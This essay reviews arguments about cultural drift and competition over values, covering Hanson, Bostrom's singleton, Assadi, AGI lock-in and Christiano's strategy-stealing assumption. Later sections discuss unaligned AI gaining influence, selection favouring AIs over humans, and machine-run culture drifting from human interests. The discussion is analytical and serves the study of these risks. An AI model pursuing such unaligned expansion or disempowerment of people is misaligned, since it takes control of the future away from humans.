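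Hanson mentions mental illness, addiction and loneliness as possible further symptoms, but he relies mainly on falling fertility, which has more than one explanation. Contraception could have lowered birth rates without any change in what people valued. His framework can accommodate this, because it counts fast-changing surroundings as one of the dangers. But the more contraception is the cause, the less at fault are the activists and elites he blames for changing our norms.

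Hanson predicts that because birth rates are falling, the economy will shrink, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and our civilisation will then fall. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blogger who interviewed him considers the prediction about innovation the weakest part of the case. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were "not a forecast". Robert Boyd, Richerson's co-author, said in an interview quoted in the same essay that scientific institutions have probably made progress less dependent on population. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The case for drift doesn't depend on innovation stopping, because a group that has larger families and retains its children will eventually outgrow its neighbours even if the neighbours keep innovating.

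### Whether "drift" is the right word

Biologists use "drift" for random change with no built-in direction, but many of the changes that worry Hanson have continued in one direction for centuries. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* he lists 32 trends that might be maladaptive, including later marriage, longer schooling, weaker ties to kin, more democracy and the abolition of slavery. Cultures that changed randomly and independently would move in different directions, so a shared direction needs a cause. One possible cause is that people copy those with prestige, which may now come more from careers than from families. People who put their careers first then do well, while the group shrinks. Rutt similarly attributed the decay of firms to employees who serve their own interests at the firm's expense.

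Hanson calls any cultural change drift, whether or not it has a direction, unless it results from selection or from people following an old evolved programme for responding to circumstances, as they do when night falls or winter comes. Much biased transmission, including persuasion by argument, is therefore drift in his sense.

Hanson can reasonably call directed movement "drift", but whether the movement is directed or random affects both the forecast and the remedy. In the model, a steady push of one step per generation carries a norm 10 steps from the adaptive value when *k* is 0.1 and 100 steps when *k* is 0.01, much further than random steps of the same size would. Having more cultures is a good remedy for random movement, since some will stay near the adaptive value by luck. But if the same push acts on all of them, they will all move away from that value unless something shields them.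 This may be why Hanson cares so much about whether a culture is insular, which matters less if the movement is random.

### Whether the new norms are better reasoned

Many people would deny that the new norms are accidents, and say that people thought about the old norms and judged them inadequate. Hanson told Rutt that defenders of a change usually either point to new circumstances or claim to have learned something. Medicine has made contact with strangers less dangerous, for instance, so people can reasonably be less wary of them. Rutt suggested that the acceptance of homosexuality was a response to new circumstances, but agreed with Hanson that it sounded more like learning. Rutt had grown up among people who hated homosexuality, then worked at a Bay Area publishing company where about a fifth of the staff were gay, and saw that there was nothing wrong with them. Hanson answered that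 some past societies had been fairly open to homosexuality, so nobody had discovered anything fundamental. He also finds it hard to identify an argument against slavery that people hadn't known for a long time.

That test seems too strict. To change someone's mind, an argument only has to be new to that person. Rutt learned something from his colleagues even if an ancient Greek could have told him the same thing.

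Hanson also replies, more generally, that selection acts on what people do and reaches their deeper goals only through their actions. If members of a society that prospered under some rule drop it because they decide it never served their deeper goals, their ancestors' survival is no evidence that the new practice will work, because their ancestors didn't follow it. He thinks it is safer to extend an old goal to a case that no rule covered, as when people who want to stay alive conclude that they shouldn't set off nuclear weapons. In *i fear maladaptive culture* he adds that changes to norms that hold in all circumstances are especially hard to judge, so cultural evolution probably wouldn't have left such changes to our reasoning. Societies now depend on articulate people to notice what is wrong with a norm and propose another, and in *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* he suggests that this method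 may be too weak for so complex a task.

This supports caution about reasoned changes, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes. The old norms aren't much safer, since they survived selection in conditions that no longer exist. "Adaptive" also doesn't mean "better". Someone who thinks slavery is wrong isn't claiming that free societies leave more descendants, and wouldn't change their mind if they learned that those societies leave fewer.

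### From whose viewpoint drift is bad

In a 2024 talk on cultural drift at Manifest, a forecasting conference, Hanson urged the audience to look at culture from the outside. One listener asked in a LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, from what perspective drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and humanity carries on. The losses Hanson listed, such as innovation and liberal attitudes, are losses by the standards of the culture he was asking people to view from the outside.

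Hanson confirmed this in a reply beneath the post. He argued that we value things about our culture that will be lost if very different cultures replace it, just as Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. The outside view is meant to make people notice the threat. According to a further comment, the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage, which people might mind whatever else they value.

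I think Hanson's answer is sound, but it makes his conclusion more modest.

Hanson's argument becomes a prediction, together with an appeal to people who like what they have. It also leaves him with a problem that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes as suspiciously circular. He wants to keep some values that selection would remove, but his solution is to make the culture more adaptive, which might remove them too. In *Macro Cultural Debt*, he suggests packaging the precious parts with a culture that is adaptive overall. That could work for a value that puts its holders at little disadvantage, but it can't work for a value that is itself the reason other groups outgrow them.

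### Remedies and Hanson's doubts about them

Hanson told Rutt that people could either turn the ship of world culture or get into lifeboats. The lifeboats are insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews). These groups are hard to join, and most attempts to found new ones fail. In *Pay Pariah Cults?* he proposes paying people to create and join cultures that differ from the dominant one and could stay different.

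He sees several ways to turn the ship, and finds fault with all of them:

- **Conservatism.** Societies could test changes on a small scale before adopting them, or go back to the values of some culture that worked, such as England in 1700. But conservatives in office rarely reverse earlier changes, and it would be hard to work out which of the old values mattered.
- **A world government in charge of culture.** Managers already regulate culture inside firms, sometimes with success. But a world government would have no rivals to discipline it, and might not want to restrain change at all.
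- **"Deep multiculturalism".** Many insular societies could trade in peace while differing over family, sex and work. American counties once had wide freedom to set their own laws, but the Supreme Court took much of it away after a series of moral panics, and Hanson fears that majorities would do the same again.

Settling other stars would restore cultural variety, because distance would keep cultures apart, but that is centuries away at best. Artificial minds might restore it on Earth if they thought so fast that ordinary communication delays seemed long to them.

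When Rutt pressed him to choose, Hanson said he saw no good answers. He would rather leave the choice to futarchy, his proposal for a government that adopts whichever policies betting markets expect to achieve an agreed goal. Here the goal might be the size of the world's population in 300 years. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* he admits that futarchy is only now, after 25 years, undergoing small trials. He also asked readers to rate eight ways of changing the conditions of cultural evolution. They rated letting capitalism run everything and splitting the world into insular cultures highest, and competition among AIs at subsistence wages lowest. Such polls mostly measure what appeals to people who already follow his work.

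Letting capitalism run everything would extend competition from the system areas to the soul areas. Hanson imagines a "style agent", a firm that buys a share of your future income and in return has a large say in where you live, what you wear and which hobbies you take up. People today would ridicule anyone who lived like that. Such a firm would also select for income, which is a problem because people in rich countries have fewer children. Hanson answers that capitalists would care about the distant future if the law let foundations reinvest their returns forever. The foundations would grow until interest rates fell to the economy's growth rate, and at such low rates distant profits would be worth nearly as much as present ones.

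In a more recent post, *the end of culture*, he sets aside collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible. He thinks the remaining option is to steer culture deliberately. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps starting with firms, and build governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given. They would also have to value adaptation more, which he expects to be the hardest part. They might do so indirectly, by adopting a goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people living in space. He adds that drift might end soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy, since capitalism already runs most of the AI world. One difficulty with the plan for humans is that people would have to change their values deliberately before they could control how their values change.

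### How weak selection would end

Hanson expects that nobody will solve the problem. He thinks our culture will keep drifting until poverty, disease, war or fragmentation makes selection strong again, or until insular groups with large families replace it. Selection is weak now because we are rich, peaceful and closely connected, and he thinks drift will eventually destroy those conditions. The argument therefore fits his forecast that selection will decide what the far future values. It also implies that selection did not favour most of the values that spread during the past century, and he gives them poor odds of lasting.

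One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that the replacements would stay as they are. As the Amish multiply, some may rediscover liberal values, split off and become the majority, which would recreate today's situation. Hanson similarly writes in *Macro Cultural Debt* that the civilisations that replace ours will fall too, until system change slows greatly or somebody finds a way to make soul culture adapt quickly.

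If so, selection would return in bursts, with long periods of drift between them. The groups Hanson expects to win next have large families because of their religion and customs, not because they value descendants in the abstract. Their victory would therefore be only a small step towards the single goal he predicts for the far future. That goal would emerge only after strong selection over a very long time. If *This is the Dream Time* is right, such selection might not arrive until there is little left to discover and our descendants live too far apart to share a culture.

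## The view that competition over values can be ended

Hanson thinks that stopping evolution would take a strong world government and would probably end badly. Other writers share much of his view of what competition does to values but reach a different conclusion. They argue that if selection would leave our descendants with values nobody today would choose, a civilisation that removed the selection pressure could keep its values, or change them only when it decided to.

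### Bostrom's two dystopias

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was attacking what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution has led from simple cells to conscious minds and will keep improving things. Some of that past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before it produced intelligent observers, every such observer would still live on one of the exceptions. And even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may not last.

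He described two ways life could keep growing more complex and still lose everything we care about. Both involve uploads, which, like Hanson's ems, are software copies of human brains.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads compete for work and begin to buy abilities they used to supply themselves. An upload rents arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, and finally lets a hired module read its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Cheaper rivals gradually displace uploads that prefer to do their own thinking, and eventually there may be no human-like minds left. If none of the replacements is conscious, a rich and technologically advanced society will contain nobody who can enjoy it. Bostrom doesn't mind if machines replace biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

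In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship come from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that these dispositions will remain an advantage. Perhaps the fittest minds of the future will do only dull, repetitive work to improve some measure of output by a tiny fraction.

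These scenarios sound far-fetched partly because people today have far fewer children than they could. Few men, for example, donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Human reproduction is also slow, so the economy has long grown faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom thought that an upload population might double in days. Settling space would not stop the population from outgrowing its resources, because a sphere expanding at the speed of light has only eight times the volume after 2,000 years that it had after 1,000. A population that doubles just once a century grows 1,024-fold in that time, leaving each member with 1/128 as much as before.

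Bostrom considered the hope that play and art would survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to survive with it, and people may dance, joke and write poetry for similar reasons. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads needn't reproduce sexually. They could also hire auditors to certify their qualities, as lenders now check bank statements rather than borrowers' watches. And many such signals have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. Art might still survive, but signalling is a poor guarantee of its survival.

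Minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, could lose the competition without dying out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start with 99% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 1% a year, while their rivals' grows by 2%. After 1,000 years the eudaemonic agents are about 21,000 times richer, but they own only about half a percent of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on comparing the outcome with the best one available, and someone who compared it with the starting point might consider it a good outcome.

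### Why he thinks only a singleton could steer evolution

If evolution is heading toward one of these dystopias, people could try to stop the dangerous competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate random mistakes in copying. But new kinds of mind can also result from combining modules, adding abilities, learning or growing up. Preventing all these changes would require a static society, which Bostrom thought undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to do it.

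He preferred to change which traits help agents prosper. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who prospers. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise human-like minds, so that firms used outsourcing only where it brought the greatest returns and eudaemonic agents always had a niche. It wouldn't need to drive out all other agents. Robots without consciousness might even increase total wealth enough to leave eudaemonic agents better off.

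Bostrom doubted that a free market could do this unaided, even though people who value such minds can pay for them. Stronger rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or buy favourable laws, and unowned parts of space would go to whoever got there first. There is also a free-rider problem, because millions of people might want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

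He still worried that some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, would develop other preferences. In the earlier example of families, a steady flow of converts could cancel an advantage in births. Here both effects would work against the eudaemonic agents, who would grow more slowly and also lose some successors.

A tax or subsidy can protect play only as far as the government's power extends. A country that subsidised play would produce less than a rival that didn't, so selection would begin again among countries. The first country might even give up its policy early because it foresaw this. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could survive without being as productive as possible.

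A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It might leave most people alone and allow many experiments, as long as it could step in later. To keep control across interstellar distances, it could send out only colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on to their offspring, or it could delay settlement until it knew how to make such colonists.

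The "only" in Bostrom's claim is less restrictive than it sounds, because he counts almost any arrangement that permanently ends competition as a singleton. He also considered a war in which minds could bind themselves permanently to one side. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning coalition and stay safe from then on, even though nobody had planned a world order. Bostrom replied that the coalition would in effect be a singleton, reached in a destructive and risky way. His conclusion also assumes that eudaemonic agents are less productive than their rivals. If minds that wanted good things for others could compete just as well, they would not need protection.

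### Farming as a change nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws finer distinctions among the possible ways to end competition over values. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition makes the world develop in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He doesn't say that such a future must be bad. Compromises don't count as evolutionary, because a future within the range that the main powers would have bargained for counts as chosen. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose also counts as chosen, as when a state lets firms compete for customers.

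The important question is whether people would have chosen the future beforehand. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that whoever lives in the future will probably think it reasonable. For example, minds that competition had shaped to love work would approve of a world full of work, but their approval wouldn't show that anyone had chosen it.

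Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming yields more food from an area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi points out that a mistake requires somebody to make a decision. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so each community could only respond to its neighbours.

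Assadi admits in the interview that nobody left memoirs from the period, so we have to use how people lived to infer what they would have wanted. Still, the example strongly supports the claim that competition can spread a way of life that leaves people worse off. Showing that farming also changed what people wanted for its own sake would require separate evidence.

It also shows that an unchosen change needn't be permanent, because industry later transformed the farming societies. Assadi thinks competition could have permanent effects in two ways. If technology eventually stops advancing, whichever practices are most advantageous at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change people's values before they gain the power to stop it, and they would then choose a future with the altered values. In the second case, it matters a great deal when people gain that power,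 because a world government founded after 10,000 years of strong selection would protect the values that had won.

Competition can look weak in modern life. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, and political constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones. He gives two reasons why this may not continue. The first is Hanson's dreamtime argument that incomes will eventually fall back to subsistence. The second is that technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage, but selection could catch up if technological change slowed down.

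### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi says that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage might each be enough to avoid an evolutionary future.

A world government could forbid profitable practices that lead to outcomes nobody wants. Political units have grown from small bands to states with global institutions, and extrapolating that trend leads to a world state. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life. States might give up power voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and became a leading power. A similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15% to perhaps 95%. Nuclear weapons might still prevent conquest, since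 a poor country that has them can deter a much richer one.

**Multilateral coordination.** Independent powers could agree on limits and enforce them without a world government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had managed this locally, including the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered fishing spots, assigned them by lot and moved along one spot each day. The fishers policed the scheme themselves, since anyone who found an intruder in their spot had reason to object. States also succeeded in their campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

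These cases are encouraging, but ending competition over values would be harder. A country loses far less by giving up a refrigerant than by giving up its best route to power. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, but a state would struggle to tell that a rival was quietly training more ruthless minds.

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational powers fail to agree. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may be unable to reveal them without weakening itself. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favoured country is now stronger and can demand more. Money held in escrow would help, and so might "treaty bots", machines the two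 sides build together to enforce an agreement.

It is doubtful that the two sides could trust such a machine. In 2015 a programming competition asked entrants to write disarmament inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a state could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid the problem by showing each other their code, but Assadi points out that this code may be almost as hard to read as a brain if the AIs resemble today's neural networks.

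Agreement would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Growing wealth might make conflict less attractive, because extra wealth matters less to someone who is already rich. Assadi notes that this is true of present human psychology, which selection could change. Better knowledge or moral reasoning might also bring people's values together, but that depends on how much influence reasoning has.

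**Defensive advantage.** If groups could easily defend themselves, they could ignore their competitors and live as they liked. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that none can affect another, which would make each permanently safe from the others. Some groups might compete hard until they were safe and only then pursue what they valued, if they could keep those values in the meantime.

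The islanders' protection lasted only until someone built better ships. Any defensive advantage that depended on technology would remain uncertain while technology was still advancing. It would also let each group choose its own future without giving humanity as a whole any say. Even a group that defended itself perfectly could still change from within.

### A lower bound on an evolutionary future

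Assadi combines the conditions in an inequality. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose the chances on the right are 50%, 60% and 50%. These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. They give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and stays in charge. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the figure falls to 12%.

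Assadi concludes that people need quite specific and confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. How confident they must be depends on how low a probability they require before dismissing it. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of holding, even if the previous ones have failed, gets a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) that all three fail, without being nearly certain of anything. But it would be odd to keep the same 80% at every stage, because distrust that prevents a world government would probably also obstruct a treaty. If the later two conditions each have only a 50% chance of holding once a world government has failed to form, the result rises to 5%.

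The result is a lower bound because any of the conditions could exist without restraining competition. In the first example, there is a 50% chance of a world government. If 40% of such governments would collapse or never use their power to restrain competition, that could add as much as 20 percentage points to the result, for a total of 35%.

The number could also be too high, because it assumes that competition without any of the three conditions always leads to an evolutionary future. Competition might instead happen to produce a world that people would have chosen, or good values might survive it unchanged. If such competition led to an evolutionary future only two times out of three, the 15% would become 10%. People can use the inequality to see which beliefs support their optimism, but not to estimate how strong selection will be, which is the main point Hanson and his critics disagree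 about.

Ending competition also isn't enough for humanity to choose its future. Assadi leaves aside whether people could know enough about the distant effects of their actions. And if Hanson is right about cultural drift, a world state without rivals could still drift from its founders' values. To keep those values, it would also have to control internal change.

### How AI could hold values fixed

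Advanced AI might make that possible. Assadi means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. If such systems did most of the work, made the important decisions and enforced the laws, and if their goals never changed, the civilisation's values might not change either. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had at one point decided those goals. This uses "humanity" loosely, since the group could be very small.

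Assadi draws on a 2022 paper about AGI and lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values keeps control for an extremely long time, and Assadi explains why AGI might achieve it where people have failed. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AGI systems need not age, and anyone who can run one can copy it. Today we pass on our values mostly in writing, which loses information and can be destroyed. An AGI could store far more detail about what its makers wanted and respond intelligently to threats to its hardware. If its goals drifted anyway, its operators could reset it to an earlier state.

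Error correction can make a stored record last far longer. Suppose that a binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping each century. The chance that it never flips in 10,000 years is only about 37%. If there are instead seven copies, and all of them are reset to the majority value once a century, the digit is lost only if at least four copies flip in the same century. The chance of that in any given century is about 1 in 3 million, so the digit would have about a 99.7% chance of lasting a million years.

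This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a virus that reached all seven would ruin the scheme. The scheme also protects only the record. People can preserve a constitution perfectly and still disagree about what it requires, and an AGI that applied old values to new situations would have to interpret them. Bostrom's point about learning also applies, since a mind can change without a copying error. In a note, he suggested that an upload could appoint a trusted copy of itself to review any changes and undo those that the original wouldn't have approved. That might work for one change at a time, but after thousands of changes, each acceptable to the most recent reviewer, a mind could still end up very different from the original.

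### How AI could strengthen selection

The features that might let AI hold values fixed could also make selection much stronger. Assadi's other main example of an evolutionary future is a world run by digital minds. Their owners could edit them directly and copy the most productive ones freely, so generations might be very short. Such minds might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. They might lose anything that didn't help, including consciousness, as Bostrom feared. In the interview, Assadi adds that minds good at using force or carrying out cyberattacks might also get copied more often.

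In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early version of the argument that AI intensifies selection. The Price equation helps to show why exact copying isn't enough to keep values stable. If every copy keeps its predecessor's goals, nothing offsets selection, just as nothing held back value B when none of its holders' children converted. So accurate copying keeps a civilisation's values stable if all its systems have the same goals, but if their goals differ, it helps the fastest-growing ones to displace the rest. Stability then depends on whether somebody can prevent rival goals from appearing, which is the problem of control that Bostrom's singleton was meant to solve.

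*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises the related concern that cultural evolution could stop depending on people. Until now, culture has needed people to carry it, which limits the spread of customs that kill their followers or appeal to nobody. If machines came to produce most culture, pass it on and act on it, an idea could spread without attracting a single person or keeping anyone alive. Campbell trusted human tastes because natural selection had shaped them, and that reason would not apply to machines choosing which ideas to spread.

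Human interests have only weakly constrained how cultures change. Farming spread even though it left people sicker and hungrier, because societies that adopted it still grew. But those societies had to keep enough people alive to work the fields. A culture that ran on machines wouldn't have even that constraint, so drift or competition could take it much further from human interests.

### The costs of ending competition

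Bostrom admitted that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, above all the risk of an oppressive regime that was both global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. A totalitarian government today has neighbours whose people live better, and it falls behind them if its economy stagnates. A global one would have neither problem, so it could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is much easier to apply correctly than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. AGI would also remove the problem of succession, a traditional weakness of dictatorships, because a ruler could appoint a successor that does not age.

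The same stability would protect a bad government as well as a good one, so it matters when a world state locks in its values. If it did so before people had worked out what they wanted, its founders' mistakes would become permanent. If it waited, competition would continue in the meantime, which is also a problem for the long reflection.

Assadi also doubts that people could do much about the problem. He measures tractability by how much people's efforts would lower the chance of a bad outcome, compared with nobody acting. The argument for an evolutionary future rests on the claim that competition has often mattered more than anyone's decisions. The more convincing that claim is, the less reason we have to expect our own decisions to stop competition. But the technology for a world government didn't exist during most of the history behind this argument, so past failures to stop competition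 are weaker evidence than they look.

Hanson replied by considering what would happen if people succeeded. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he asked which kinds of system improve with age and which decay. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep innovating. Large software systems accumulate so many connections between their parts that changes become harder and harder to make, until their owners discard them and start again. Legal codes become similarly tangled, though rulers such as Justinian have sometimes simplified them, and empires rise and fall. A world government might follow either pattern.

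The comparison with firms is less clear than the one with software. Hanson noted that firms seem to die at the same rate whatever their age, although older ones grow more slowly. In 2023 he added a study of premodern states, which he took to show that states decay with time. He left open whether a simple, modular design could protect a world government from decay.

Hanson has since worried about a competent world government. He hopes that futarchy, his system of government by betting markets, would be far more competent than existing governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, and its population could shrink comfortably towards extinction. If it instead had a long-term goal that a collapse would defeat, the same government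 might help humanity settle other star systems. Caplan's tyrants choose stagnation because it keeps them in power, whereas the residents in Hanson's example are content and perhaps nobody would have a reason to object.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that past governments were too weak to replace much competition, which may be a large part of why cultures kept adapting. Stronger governments, even ones that don't rule the world, could let societies function with less competition and drift further. Hanson expects the results to vary widely, because some places would pursue adaptive goals and others maladaptive ones. He thinks this variety would be highly adaptive in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But it would be adaptive only if selection continued, with successful places able to replace failed ones.

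Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2025 that futurists have dreamed all his life of humanity coming together to decide its fate. According to a one-line summary of another Overcoming Bias post, he thinks most solutions to cultural drift would give humanity little conscious collective control over its future. Futarchy comes closest to a deliberate choice, but people would set its goal using the values they held at the time, which Hanson says have been drifting for at least a century.

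## The view that values can survive competition unchanged

Bostrom wanted a singleton because he expected minds that care about play, art and friendship to lose to minds that only work. Other writers doubt that such minds have to lose. Selection acts on what agents do, and an agent that looks far enough ahead can work as hard, save as much and expand as fast as its rivals, then use what it gained to pursue its own values once the competition is over. If enough agents did this, competition could go on for a very long time without changing what anyone wants.

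### Competing first and spending later

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this reply in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He denied that evolution favours self-interest. Suppose that one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first will also gather resources before she starts making people happy, because otherwise the second would expand unchecked and leave her without a share to use later.

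History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offered two reasons. Animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, and humans do so only a little, so the creatures that multiplied were mostly those with a direct drive to do things that led to offspring. Reproduction also copies values badly. Each generation of children starts with new values, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Christiano thought that machine minds could escape both limits, and that selection would then favour patience, because patient investors end up with most of the wealth and people who care about the government of the next century will use their political influence to shape it. Preferences about one's own near future would eventually have very little influence.

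This view conflicts with Hanson's forecast that selection will produce minds that value having descendants. Christiano argues that a mind that wants happy people has just as much reason to multiply as one that wants descendants, provided that its successors share its goal. Selection would remove impatient minds but favor none of the others, so each long-range value would keep roughly its initial share. Whether that outcome is good depends on the starting values. Christiano guessed that, judged by his own values, a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than a world run on those values, and probably not a thousand times worse.

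He stated the idea more precisely in September 2019, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

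Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know how they will want to use it. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Christiano, following an argument by Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and each copying what it does. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the influence.

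Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail but still judged it a good enough approximation to act on. He considered the most important to be that people may be unable to build capable machines that do what they want. If every very capable machine pursued paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who also wanted paperclips.

### Growth rates and distances

The strategy requires its followers to wait. Suppose all wealth earns 2% a year, and one group reinvests all its earnings while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well, so the second group's wealth grows by 1.9% a year. The table compares this slower growth with being 1% slower at settling space, using continuous compounding.

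| Time | Lead from growing at 2.0% instead of 1.9% | Lead in volume from expanding 1% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.1-fold | 3% |
| 1,000 years | 2.7-fold | 3% |
| 10,000 years | 22,000-fold | 3% |

After 10,000 years, the second group has lost nearly its whole share by spending only a twentieth of its income on a good life. That last figure can't describe a real economy, because growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply wealth by about 10^87, and Hanson put the number of atoms within reach in a million years at only 10^70. Once growth depends on reaching new matter, the right-hand column is the better guide. If each group expands through its own region, the faster one's region has a radius 1% larger and therefore about 3% more volume (1.01³ ≈ 1.03), however long the expansion lasts. A small handicap is therefore much more dangerous during a long period of exponential growth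 than when groups settle separate regions of space.

The 3% applies only if the groups don't compete for the same stars. If they do, the faster one arrives first and may eventually surround the other. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on lock-in, analyzed this case in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). His "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, and his "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly the maximum speed, and start producing welfare only after they reach the most distant galaxies available to them.

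The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry the instructions for that later stage, but every probe already needs an enormous store of data for navigation and manufacturing, plus fuel, machinery and shielding. Shulman thought the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would cause far more variation than that.

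In an infinite universe even this handicap would eventually matter. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would make up that distance after travelling 10 trillion light-years, and could then begin to enclose their rivals. But the expansion of the universe puts all except the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the Locusts could never travel far enough to catch up. The argument depends on the handicap being tiny, because a probe that was 1% slower would fall 100 million light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion light-years.

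A commenter under the post, apparently Hanson, agreed that patient competitors could end up with a large fraction of the resources left unburned, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

Hanson had modelled the race himself. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagined colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards further oases. If *x* is the distance a seed travels and *T* the time between one generation of colonies and the next, the colonists advance at speed *x*/*T*. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the very front of the wave, where every oasis is still free, selection leaves those colonists who solve

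maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive, so its descendants multiply tenfold at each step. A rival that launched earlier, or flew faster and lost more seeds, would multiply less but reach the next stars first. As long as colonies at the front are still multiplying, a rival can give up some of that growth for speed and overtake them. This stops only when, on average, one seed from each colony survives. By then the colonists at the front are turning everything they gather into speed, which is the "burning" in the paper's title.

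Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, that colonies are free to choose their own strategies, and that colonists' values vary or mutate enough for selection to find the fastest. Shulman disputed the last assumption because he expected error correction to make mutations far rarer in machines than in living things. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the short settlement distances in Hanson's model give selection many generations to act on. The paper's own model has a few long jumps, which leave selection much less opportunity.

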